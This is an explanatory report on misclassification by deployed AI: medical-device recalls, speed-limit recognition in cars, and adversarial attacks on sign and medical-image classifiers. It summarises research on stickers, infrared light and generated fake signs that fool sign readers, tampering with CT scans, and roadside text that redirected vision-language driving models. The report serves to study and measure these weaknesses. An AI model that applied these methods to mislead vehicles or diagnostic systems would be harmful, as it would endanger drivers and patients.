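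The clearest case of a mislabelled image involves Sonio Detect, software that helps analyse prenatal ultrasound scans. A report alleged that it "wrongly labels fetal structures" and associates them with the wrong body parts. (Reuters dates the report to June 2025 in the article's text but to June 2022 in a pull quote.) The report doesn't mention harm to any patient or say how often the mistake occurred. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, replied that the report indicated no safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action.

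### Recalls

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a report, because the manufacturer has usually concluded that something needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices, counting a recall that covered three devices as three events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 events, and another 44 involved delays or a loss of function. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

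"Diagnostic or measurement errors" is a broader category than misclassification, and it is based on the cause the manufacturer gave. Among the 691 devices cleared by July 2023, some were recalled because they could flip an image left to right, and one because it could bring up another patient when a doctor compared scans. Either fault could lead to a wrong diagnosis without a classifier error. At least one recall was for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment, which is much closer to the failures that hospital studies measure.

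About 43% of the recall events (79 of 182) came within a year of the device's clearance. But few devices were recalled at all in that time. Lee and colleagues estimate that, of all the devices, 96.6% got through the first year without a recall and 91.8% got through five years.

The 43% is about double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. Reuters describes this as twice the recall rate, but the figures compare how early recalls happen, not how likely a device is to be recalled. A group with many new products will also show a high share of early recalls even if those products are no worse than older ones, because a product cleared in December 2023, for example, could only have had an early recall by November 2024.

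### What predicts a recall

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. They suggest that investor pressure may lead public companies to launch products too quickly. Another explanation is that large public companies make many of the scanners, which have more parts that can fail than software-only products. The study accounted for medical specialty and year of clearance, but not for whether the product included hardware.

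Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did include hardware, and it was the strongest predictor of recall. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices. The recall rate was 12.1% for products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers estimated a hazard ratio of 4.45 (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66), meaning that at any given time a combined product not yet recalled was about four and a half times as likely to be recalled as standalone software.

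The evidence linking clinical studies to fewer recalls is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. In the raw figures, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The adjusted model predicts a smaller difference. For a typical product with no reported problems, the one-year recall risk is 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the wide intervals around these figures overlap heavily. For devices whose records didn't show clearly whether there had been a study, the hazard ratio was 1.39 (interval 0.84 to 3.52). Ren and colleagues treated this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

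Earlier reports of problems in use were associated with about three times the hazard of a recall, though the interval for this estimate also just includes 1. Reports coded as having insufficient information were associated with a similar increase. Manufacturers had recalled half of the 18 devices with that code, which suggests that even a vague report can be a warning sign of a recall.

*PROACTIVE-AI* (2026) tries to predict, when a device is cleared, whether it will be recalled. The number of patients in clinical trials influenced the model's predictions more than any other feature. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding on validation, but the model was built on their dataset, so the result is not independent confirmation.

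### Are injuries rare, or just rarely reported?

The totals are low for more than a thousand authorised products. Medical AI may seldom hurt anyone, or the reporting system may be unable to detect the technology's most important kind of failure, the missed diagnosis. The count alone can't show which is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software contributes to 1,000 missed diagnoses. If a third come to light, staff trace a tenth of those to the software, and someone reports a tenth of the traced cases, the FDA receives about three reports. It would receive the same number if software had contributed to only three missed diagnoses and someone had reported them all.

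Some of the data supports the more reassuring interpretation. Most reports describe malfunctions without an injury, and doctors normally read the scans too, so they can catch many of the software's mistakes. Manufacturers also sometimes report more than they have to. HeartFlow, which analyses blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans, reported an injury after a patient with a negative result later turned out to need urgent treatment. The company investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software. If companies always reported this readily, a low number of reports would be some evidence that the devices are safe.

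A missed diagnosis often isn't a malfunction under the FDA's rules. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. That single result can't show a fault, because one in five patients given that prediction should be healthy. Only results from many patients can reveal that the probabilities are unreliable, and the reporting system deals with individual cases. Likewise, a program cleared with a sensitivity of 92% is performing as expected when it misses 8% of strokes, even though each of those patients may be seriously harmed. Doctors who find a program useless may also stop looking at its results without telling anyone.

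The mix of reports fits this explanation. People report a machine arm that hits a patient because they see it happen, while a false negative looks like a normal result. Only two of Babic and colleagues' 943 reports carry QAS, the FDA's product code for software that triages scans, yet the commercial program that Voter and colleagues tested missed about 27 brain bleeds at a single hospital. The search that produced the 266 reports covered software that detects blocked arteries in the brain but found no reports about it, although the FDA had warned healthcare providers that misunderstanding the software's purpose could lead to misdiagnosis.

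Recalls provide another check on MAUDE, the database that is supposed to give early warning of problems. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' sample, 29 had no MAUDE report that the researchers could find. Among the 691 devices cleared by July 2023, 40 were recalled, and no report was found for 26 of them. In both groups, that is about two thirds of the recalled devices. Some may have had reports under another name, and some manufacturers may have found the fault themselves before it hurt anyone. Recall counts can miss problems too, since Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that the manufacturer hadn't labelled as recalls. According to *From model failure to system harm* (2026), 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software version updates, though many of these may have had nothing to do with safety.

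On balance, the second reading is better for missed diagnoses, because hospital studies show that misses happen regularly and almost none of them appear in the database. Injuries may still be uncommon, since the same studies show doctors catching many of the misses. The low totals are more informative for sudden, visible harm, such as an injury from surgery or a moving machine part, though they still don't give a rate.

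Other sources don't fill the gap yet. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found only three products with studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. In August 2026 the patient safety organisation ECRI opened its own reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network may collect malfunctions that hospitals aren't required to report to the FDA, but someone still has to notice the error first. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) argues for active surveillance using data from routine care. For example, a hospital could compare stroke software's result on every scan with the patient's final diagnosis and count the misses that nobody reported.

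## How often cars on sale misread speed limits

Misread speed limits are among the easier classifier errors to measure in products on sale, because anyone in the car can compare the limit on the dashboard with the sign outside. A hospital, by contrast, may wait months to learn that its software missed a cancer. Since July 2024, every new car in the EU has needed intelligent speed assistance, which displays the limit and warns or slows a driver who exceeds it.

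### Camera, map or both

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958*, which sets the technical rules, lets cars find the limit by reading road signs, receiving signals from roadside equipment, using a digital map, or combining these methods. A camera can read a temporary limit at roadworks, but it can't read a sign behind a parked van, and many limits don't appear as a number on any sign. In Bulgaria and Czechia, for example, the sign at the edge of a town sets a limit of 50 km/h without showing the number. Unger and Schubert (2018), in *Qualitative assessment of Intelligent Speed Adaptation (ISA) systems*, a study for the motoring organisation FIA Region I, found that in 44% of the German accidents they examined, drivers had to work out the limit from the kind of road.

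A map can supply those limits, but it goes out of date, and an error in satellite positioning can place the car on a neighbouring road with a different limit. Manufacturers must offer free map updates at least once a year until the car is seven years old, after which they may charge for them.

The regulation sets no rule for choosing between the camera and the map when they disagree. A car that always follows the camera can show a motorway driver the limit of 50 from a sign on a slip road, while one that always follows the map misses temporary limits at roadworks. The approval tests rule out always following the map, because testers put up at least three signs that aren't in it and the car must show each new limit within two seconds of passing the sign. A car with only a map would fail unless it received live data from other vehicles.

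Many manufacturers combine map data with camera images. According to Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety ratings, the MG ZS Hybrid does this. When signs are hidden, missing or ambiguous and the system has no limit to show, it may display an assumed one, but only with a question mark beside it.

### What the EU requires

Besides the test with three signs, each type of car has to pass a drive of about 400 km on public roads. It must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road (urban, non-urban, and motorways or dual carriageways). Each type must make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness.

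Many of the hardest signs don't count toward the accuracy requirement. Testers leave out the stretch of road after a sign that is missing, partly hidden or twisted, or that doesn't make clear which lanes, vehicles or times of day it covers. Cars also don't have to meet the requirement in fog, heavy rain, snow or blinding sunlight. But if the car gets an excluded sign right, the manufacturer can ask the testers to count it.

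Suppose, as an invented example, that excluded signs set the limit on 40 km of a 400 km route. The car shows the right limit for 20 km of those and for 324 km of the other 360. Its official score is 324/360, or 90%. If the testers agree to count the 20 km it got right, the score rises to 344/380, or 90.5%. Over the whole route, the car was right for 344 km out of 400, or 86%. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, warned about these exclusions while the Commission was drafting the rule, and said that real accuracy was "possibly much lower than 90%".

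The draft also had a minimum score for individual signs. ETSC wanted it set at 99% for signs that show a number and 95% for other limits. The final rule has no such minimum for the road drive, only the distance-based measure.

### Three cars over 4,500 miles

In June 2026, Thatcham Research published a test that used both measures. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, Thatcham's team spent more than three weeks driving an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y on a wide variety of roads, covering just over 4,500 miles. They recorded how far each car drove with the correct limit on display, and whether the display was right each time the limit changed. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* adds that they ignored delays of up to two seconds and counted both missed changes and wrong numbers as errors.

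The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Car | Distance with the correct limit | Limit changes shown correctly | Average length of an error, as a share of the stretch between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | 17% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | About 12% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 34% |

All three cars beat the EU's 90% threshold, but the MG got about one speed-limit change in four wrong, and even the BMW got one in ten wrong. The MG could still pass because its errors lasted, on average, for only part of the distance between changes. Suppose it drives 100 miles and the limit changes 100 times, once a mile on average. It gets 25.7 changes wrong but shows the wrong limit for only 8.7 miles, so the average error lasts 8.7/25.7 = 0.34 miles, about a third of the average distance between changes. If some of the 8.7 miles came from false readings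 between changes, the errors that began at a change were even shorter.

This could happen in two ways. The display may correct itself partway along, for example when the car passes a repeater sign. Or it may stay wrong until the limit next changes, with most of the errors on short stretches. A 30 mph village a third of a mile long, between two long 60 mph roads, would fit the figures. The second case would be worse for safety, because the display would be wrong all the way through the village, but we can't tell from the scores which happened.

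They also don't show how wrong each reading was. Yousif Al-Ani, who leads Thatcham's work on driver assistance, told Auto Express that the Tesla's readings were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's errors were much larger. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, namely 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph.

Thatcham tested only three cars and says that their systems represent about 10% of those in new cars, so the market average could be better or worse. The test took place in Britain, where the law did not require the technology in 2024, according to the RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*. Some coverage of Thatcham's test says it does.

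### Which score matters for safety

The score for changes is the better guide because the display is most useful just after the limit changes. Someone who has been on the same road for ten minutes usually knows the limit. A score based on distance gives a lot of weight to long stretches of motorway where nothing changes. On a 400 km test drive with 100 km in towns, a car could show the wrong limit for 20 km in towns, or 24 minutes at 50 km/h, and still score 95% if it made no other mistakes.

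However, the score for changes counts a missed rise from 30 to 60 the same as a missed drop from 60 to 30. A missed rise leads to an unnecessary warning, but the driver gets no warning after a missed drop and, if relying on the display, may enter a village at twice the limit. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* makes the same distinction, calling limits that are too high dangerous and limits that are too low frustrating. A proper safety measure would count how far the car drives while showing too high a limit and how much too high it is, which neither the EU's score nor Thatcham's does.

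Euro NCAP had earlier rated the speed assistance in both the MG and the BMW "adequate", according to Autocar, after a much shorter drive of about 100 km. Since 2026, it has driven each model more than 2,000 km in at least three countries, with its own sensors recording the true limits. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* reports that, to earn five stars, a car now needs a score of at least 80% for identifying changes and showing the correct limit, with a 10% tolerance. If Euro NCAP counted errors as Thatcham did, the MG would fall short and the Tesla would narrowly pass. Al-Ani thinks the minimum for changes should probably be 90%.

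The IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft from an institute that US insurers fund, checks the display and the warnings on a straight, flat, closed track. The results therefore won't show how often cars misread signs on real roads.

### Why cars misread ordinary signs

Tape or stickers can fool a sign reader, but the errors in Thatcham's test happened on ordinary roads. The car may often read the number correctly but apply it wrongly. For example, a 50 sign on a slip road is for drivers leaving the motorway, and a number on the back of a lorry can show the lorry's own top speed. The EU rule lets testers disregard errors caused by realistic, stationary signs that don't apply to the car, but an error caused by a sticker on a moving lorry counts against the car.

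Limits that depend on the time of day are another problem. The University of Queensland (2026) describes a 100-day road test of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that also chooses the car's speed. FSD drove smoothly in many situations but had trouble with time-restricted limits, such as those in school zones. In Europe, the regulation lets a speed display assume the most common condition instead of checking the time, and the test drive counts that assumption as correct. If a school's lower limit applies for only an hour or two a day, the car may show the higher limit while children are arriving.

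Cameras can fail to read electronic signs that people read easily. The signs' lights switch on and off many times a second, too fast for people to notice, and a camera with a short exposure may capture some of them while they are off. In its list of signs, the EU therefore assumes that electronic ones refresh at least 1,000 times a second. The Tesla in Thatcham's test had difficulty with LED signs, possibly for this reason. It also did worse in the countryside, where its map data was poorer.

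Dirt and weather affect both the sign and the camera. Menon (2026), in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*, notes that recognition can fail if something covers the sign or the camera. The EU requires a warning light when something blocks the camera, but not for a temporary problem such as sun glare. Unger and Schubert, reviewing studies up to 2018, put the average error rate at about 10% in normal dry conditions and assumed 15% to 25% in rain or at night. Those figures are old, and the higher range is partly guesswork. Of the accidents they examined, 52% happened on damp, wet or otherwise slippery roads and 42% at twilight or night, so a test in good conditions leaves out many of the conditions in which accidents happen.

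Some errors occur because a classifier without an "unknown" option gives every object one of its labels, even when none of them fits. This could explain some of the impossible limits in Thatcham's test. A network that works across Europe needs a label for 100, which is a normal limit in km/h, and it could give that label to a smudged or unfamiliar British sign. The 5 and 10 mph readings may instead come from real signs, since British car parks often have them and a camera may see one from the road.

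Al-Ani suggests that manufacturers filter out any limit that doesn't exist in the country where the car is. This wouldn't catch plausible mistakes, such as showing 60 in a 30 zone, which are more dangerous.

### When the car sets its own speed

If the system only gives warnings, a wrong limit has a modest direct effect. If the car misreads a 50 km/h limit as 30, a driver doing 50 will see a flashing symbol within 1.5 seconds and, in a car that uses sound, hear a warning a second or two later. The sound must stop within five seconds. If the car misreads a 30 limit as 50, a driver doing 50 gets no warning, which is no worse than driving a car without the system unless the driver trusts the display over the sign.

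A misreading matters more when it sets the car's speed. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Assistance* (2026) defines a type of cruise control that adopts the detected limit, with or without the driver's confirmation. Without confirmation, a false 10 mph reading on a fast road could make the car brake needlessly. Awan's *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (2026) reports Thatcham's warning that implausible limits can cause harsh braking or acceleration in such cars. Even at 3 m/s², the EU's maximum for braking by speed assistance itself, a car would slow from 70 mph to about 57 mph in two seconds, which might surprise the driver behind. Thatcham described this as a risk, and the coverage of its test mentions no crash.

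A test by Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, provides some direct evidence of a car speeding while it displays the wrong limit. The group drove about 400 km in Belgium with Tesla's FSD over three days in July 2026, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h roads the group tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. With firm braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 19 metres to stop from 44 km/h, compared with 9 metres from 30 km/h.

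The screen showed that the car had recognised the 30 signs, yet it often displayed a limit of 50. The headline's "misreads" is therefore a little misleading, because the classifier seems to have read the signs correctly and a later step chose the wrong number. The software may have given priority to a map or to a default limit for towns. The EU's list gives 50 as the standard answer for a Belgian town sign and makes 30 optional for cars that can tell which region they are in. Tesla did not respond to Reuters, so this explanation remains a guess.

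It is also unclear how far the wrong limit caused the speeding. In September 2026, Tesla published a study saying that cars using FSD don't speed excessively and match the traffic around them. Matching traffic could also mean driving at 44 km/h on a road where other drivers ignore the limit. The Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system, replied that the driver "remains 100% responsible". That may settle the legal question, but a driver who has missed the sign and checks the screen will see 50 and have no reason to slow down.

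### Drivers who switch the system off

Drivers can switch speed assistance off, although it comes back on each time they start the car. Al-Ani says wrong limits are "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off", but the reports of Thatcham's test give no figure for how many do.

The older figures come mostly from ETSC, which was arguing in 2020 against allowing sound warnings. The navigation company TomTom found that 79% of users of one of its apps had turned on an audible speed warning, and that 30% of those later turned it off. These people had chosen the warning, so the share who turn it off could be higher among drivers who never asked for it. A survey by the carmakers' association ACEA found that drivers would be 90% likely to switch off a system that used sound, though people don't always do what they say in surveys.

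More recent data suggests that professional drivers, at least, switch off speed assistance less often. In ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), which covers more than 500 truck drivers, 16% turned off speed assistance and 56% lane keeping. For comparison, FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026) found that 12.8% of drivers switch off adaptive cruise control, a system they generally like.

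None of these surveys shows that misread signs are the reason. Drivers may dislike the sound even when the limit is right. In a University of Leeds simulator study commissioned by ETSC, 30 people rated a sound warning useful but unsatisfactory, and the most annoying of the five types they tried. Errors probably add to the annoyance, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Switching the system off makes a car no more dangerous than one that never had it, but the driver loses the safety benefit. ETSC cites research suggesting that systems that push back on the accelerator or limit the car's speed could prevent 20% to 25% of fatal collisions, and that visual warnings alone could prevent 5% to 10%. If 30% of drivers switched the system off, and they were typical of all drivers, those ranges would shrink to 14% to 17.5% and 3.5% to 7%. The drivers who switch it off may well be the ones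 who speed most, in which case the loss would be larger.

Better figures should exist, because under the EU regulation manufacturers must report how long or how far people drive with the system on and off. National authorities had to pass the totals to the Commission every six months for two years from July 2024, but the results don't appear to be public. Publishing them alongside each model's accuracy would show whether drivers of the less accurate cars switch the system off more often.

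### Stop signs and other signs

Much less is known about other types of sign. The EU regulation's catalogue covers signs that set or end a speed limit, including those for towns and motorways, but not stop signs, and Thatcham tested only speed limits. A car can meet the 90% requirement without anyone checking whether it recognises a stop sign. The Belgian group also filmed the Tesla trying to overtake cyclists on streets where that is illegal, but it's unclear from the videos whether the software missed the signs or didn't apply the rule. For stop signs, most of the evidence comes from crashes and traffic violations, and there is seldom a count of the signs that cars obeyed.

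## Deliberately altered signs and medical images

The cars in Thatcham's test misread ordinary speed limit signs. Researchers have also deliberately altered signs and scans to make classifiers mislabel them, and they call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Most of these experiments used networks that researchers had built or downloaded. The few tests on commercially available cars gave much more mixed results.

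### Why a small change can flip a label

A classifier in effect divides all possible images into regions, one for each label. The border between two regions, where both labels get the same score, is a decision boundary. A picture of a stop sign can look nothing like a speed limit sign to a person and still lie close to the boundary between the two labels, because a picture consists of thousands of numbers and tiny changes to all of them can together change the label.

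A picture of the size used in the German benchmark consists of 6,912 numbers, each from 0 to 255. In a hypothetical example with only two labels, the score for "stop" is 2 points ahead of the score for "speed limit", which gives "stop" a share of 88%. Changing any one number by a single step moves the lead by 0.001 points, up or down depending on the direction of the step. If camera noise shifts every number by one step at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the lead typically moves by about √6,912 × 0.001 = 0.08 points. If someone chooses every step to narrow the lead, the effects add up to 6,912 × 0.001 = 6.9 points. "Stop" is then 4.9 points behind, with a share below 1%, and the change to the picture is too small to see.

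Real networks are more complicated, but many behave similarly enough over small changes for the trick to work. Random noise almost never produces the right combination of steps, so a network can do well on thousands of ordinary test pictures and still fail on a deliberately altered one.

Finding the combination normally requires access to the network, or at least to its scores, and carmakers keep their networks secret. But *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) notes that a picture altered to fool one network often fools others. An attacker could therefore develop the alteration on a public network and hope that it also fools the car's network.

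Real signs are harder to attack than image files. A camera can't pick up a change of one brightness step in 255 on a sign across the street, and the picture changes with distance, angle and light as the car approaches. Most alterations to real signs are therefore visible, and the people who design them try to make them look harmless.

### Stickers on a stop sign and tape on a speed limit

In the best-known demonstration, from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in all the pictures taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames from a car driving towards it. Similar stickers caused a second classifier, trained on German signs, to misclassify 87.5% of frames.

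The researchers had built both classifiers themselves and had full access to them; neither was a product. Both received pictures already cropped to the sign, so the experiment didn't test whether a detector would find it. The attack worked again when *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) repeated it on the same American classifier, which gave the intended wrong label 95.6% of the time and some wrong label every time.

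*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. The team started with several stickers on a 35 mph sign and kept removing them until only a two-inch strip of black tape was left, and the car still displayed 85 mph.

On these cars, a driver could set the cruise control to the detected speed limit by pulling a lever twice. When a researcher did so, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and he braked well before it reached that speed. Fortune (2020) reports that nobody was hurt and that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. A 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera did not misread the sign, although McAfee calls its testing of that car "very limited". Mobileye and Tesla had no plans at the time to fix the older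 system.

The stop sign experiment fooled a research network and the tape fooled an ageing commercial product, so neither result shows how many current cars would fail.

### Four cars on a car park roof

To answer that question in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four of these five cars: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, a 2023 Toyota Camry, a 2023 Nissan Sentra, a 2023 Mazda CX-30 and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. As agreed with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which car they left out or which result belongs to which car.

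They reproduced three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, each meant to stop the car from detecting a sign at all. They chose these attacks because each had already worked on networks other than the one used to design it. They made two versions of each attack, each using a different public network, for both a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. Then they drove each car past the signs three times for each combination, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

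| Car | Sign | Attack versions that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 |

(Car 1 doesn't read speed limits, and cars 3 and 4 don't read stop signs.)

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on unfamiliar networks. But the two combinations that worked, one version of RP2 and one of SIB, hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs.

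The earlier results on research networks also poorly predicted which attack would work on the cars. The reported success rates on unfamiliar networks were 18.9% for RP2, the lowest, 46.1% for SIB, and 89.8% for FTE. FTE had also fooled an unnamed commercial car in its inventors' own test, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

Nobody outside the companies knows for certain why car 2's stop sign function was so vulnerable when its speed limit function was not. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned detection differently for each sign, perhaps to avoid false alarms, or may be using an older network design. An attack designed on a public network works on a car only if the two networks share a weakness, and there is no reason to expect the same weakness in every car, or in every function of one car.

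With only three runs per combination, an attack that hides the sign half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight, so some attacks that scored zero may work fairly often. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by all five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four, so it is better to treat the study as evidence about those four models.

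### How a car's memory changes the outcome

The researchers also found that some cars keep signs in memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there, but Car 1 did not.

If a car keeps signs in memory, an attacker who wants to hide one has to fool the car during the whole approach, because a single clear view is enough for the car to store the sign. An attacker who wants the car to detect a nonexistent sign has to fool it only once.

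Earlier studies mostly measured success as the share of video frames in which the attack worked. Wang and colleagues propose a measure that takes memory into account. They divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. If the car can normally read the sign from a distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign, then m = d/(v × t). If the attack works in stretch i with probability f_i, then

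chance of hiding a sign = f_1 × f_2 × … × f_m,

chance of making a fake sign appear = 1 − (1 − f_1) × (1 − f_2) × … × (1 − f_m).

If an attack works half the time in each of five stretches, it has about a 3% chance (0.5^5) of hiding a sign and about a 97% chance of making one appear. The older measure gives 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues then recalculated the success of the three hiding attacks on research networks, using printed stop signs outdoors. "Known network" means the network used to design the attack. The figures for other networks are averages over six networks.

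| Attack | Known network, share of frames | Known network, with memory | Other networks, share of frames | Other networks, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The adjustment for memory has the opposite effect on fake signs. SIB also has a version that makes a stop sign appear, and with memory included, it succeeds 87.6% of the time on the known network and 64.2% on others.

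The new measure is an improvement, but it probably makes hiding attacks look less dangerous than they are. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the stretches are independent, but whatever fools a network at 30 metres may well fool it at 20. The measure also counts an attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it. RP2 hid the stop sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres and did worst between 5 and 10 metres, where it worked in only 10% of frames. A car doing 30 mph needs about 22 metres to stop with firm braking, so first detecting the sign at 8 metres would be too late.

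The speed of the test also matters. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The cars on the roof therefore had about six times as long to detect the sign as they would on many roads.

Memory does not fully explain the results on the four cars either. Car 1, which had no memory for signs, resisted every attack, and car 2 remembered signs but still missed the altered ones. Wang and colleagues call memory only a possible major factor. Differences between the manufacturers' networks may matter more.

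### Fake signs, infrared light and worn paint

A later test supports the prediction that it is easier to make a car detect a fake sign than to hide a real one from it. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or advertising but that a network classifies as a traffic sign. They drove two commercial cars of unnamed brands past the pictures, ten times for each set-up, and cleared the cars' memory between runs. In 97% of runs, the car's display showed a sign that wasn't there, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning of children crossing.

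These were products in use, but the test covered only what appeared on the display. The evidence that a fake sign could make a car brake comes from a simulator, where a virtual car stopped for a fake stop sign in all ten runs. The disguise was also imperfect, since 21% of the 121 people who looked at the pictures thought they contained a real sign, and only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life.

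The same paper suggests why people and networks disagree. When the researchers generated stop signs without the word "STOP", only 19% of people recognised them, but the network recognised them 82% of the time. People seem to rely on the word, while the network seems to rely more on shape and colour.

In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues altered signs with infrared light, which people can't see but some cameras can detect. In physical tests, this changed the labels that research networks gave the signs, with success rates of up to 100%, including from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The attack works only if the camera has no infrared filter. The researchers say that many modern cars lack one, and they informed Tesla, Mercedes and Mobileye, among others. They also built a detector for such attacks that did very well in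 their tests.

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text and can therefore mistake text by the road for an instruction. *CHAI* (2025) reports that printed text could change the driving commands of a small robotic vehicle. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a driving model shown edited street scenes turned right because of an advertisement. It also ignored a "Road Closed" sign when told to drive forward, an error that requires no attacker.

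Signs can also become damaged without an attacker. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a program on photographs of damaged signs to add realistic rust, fading, cracks and dirt to pictures of clean ones. The program then searched for the damage most likely to mislead a given classifier. Averaged over eight research classifiers, the altered pictures misled the classifier 91% of the time on one set of signs and 93% on another. The same pictures misled classifiers that the search had not used between 28% and 64% of the time on average, depending on the signs and the network used for the search. The researchers also photographed printed signs with a phone, but they did not test a car.

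The 91% and 93% are for simulated damage that a computer picked for its effect. A September 2026 article in Automotive Testing Technology International can therefore mislead when it describes this work as showing how "naturally occurring damage" can cause misclassification. On photographs of signs with real damage, a classifier without special training was right 90.1% of the time. Training it on the simulated damage raised this to 95.4%, which cut the errors by about half. This is probably the study's most useful result, since worn signs are common and attacks on signs are, as far as anyone knows, uncommon.

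### Motives for altering a medical image

An attacker gains little by altering a road sign but could make money by altering a medical image. Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that billing fraud is a likely motive. Some American doctors already exaggerate diagnoses to get higher payments. If an insurer used a classifier to check that a mole looked malignant before paying for its removal, a dishonest clinic could alter the photograph until the classifier labelled it malignant. A company running a drug trial might also be tempted to alter scans if software used them to measure whether the drug had worked.

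Finlayson and colleagues showed that a change too small to see could flip a research network's label for a harmless mole to "malignant". They had earlier done the same to research networks that read chest X-rays and photographs of the retina.

In the fraud example, the patient may lose a harmless mole, but the classifier's error mainly costs the insurer money. Mirsky and colleagues examined a more dangerous kind of tampering, also in 2019. They trained a network to add realistic lung tumours to CT scans or remove real ones. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and found no cancer in about 95% of those with a tumour removed. Even after the researchers told them about it, the radiologists accepted 60% of the added tumours and missed 87% of the removals. A lung cancer detection program misclassified every altered scan.

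These scans fool people as well as classifiers, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. A classifier that reports no tumour in such a scan has labelled the image correctly, but the image no longer matches the patient. Making the classifier more robust wouldn't help. The hospital would need to protect the file between the scanner and the reader. Mirsky and colleagues tested that protection at a hospital, with its permission, and intercepted and altered scans on its working network.

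In 2021, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that altered mammograms misled a neural network built for research 69% of the time. Five radiologists who were asked to pick out the altered images each caught between 29% and 71% of them.

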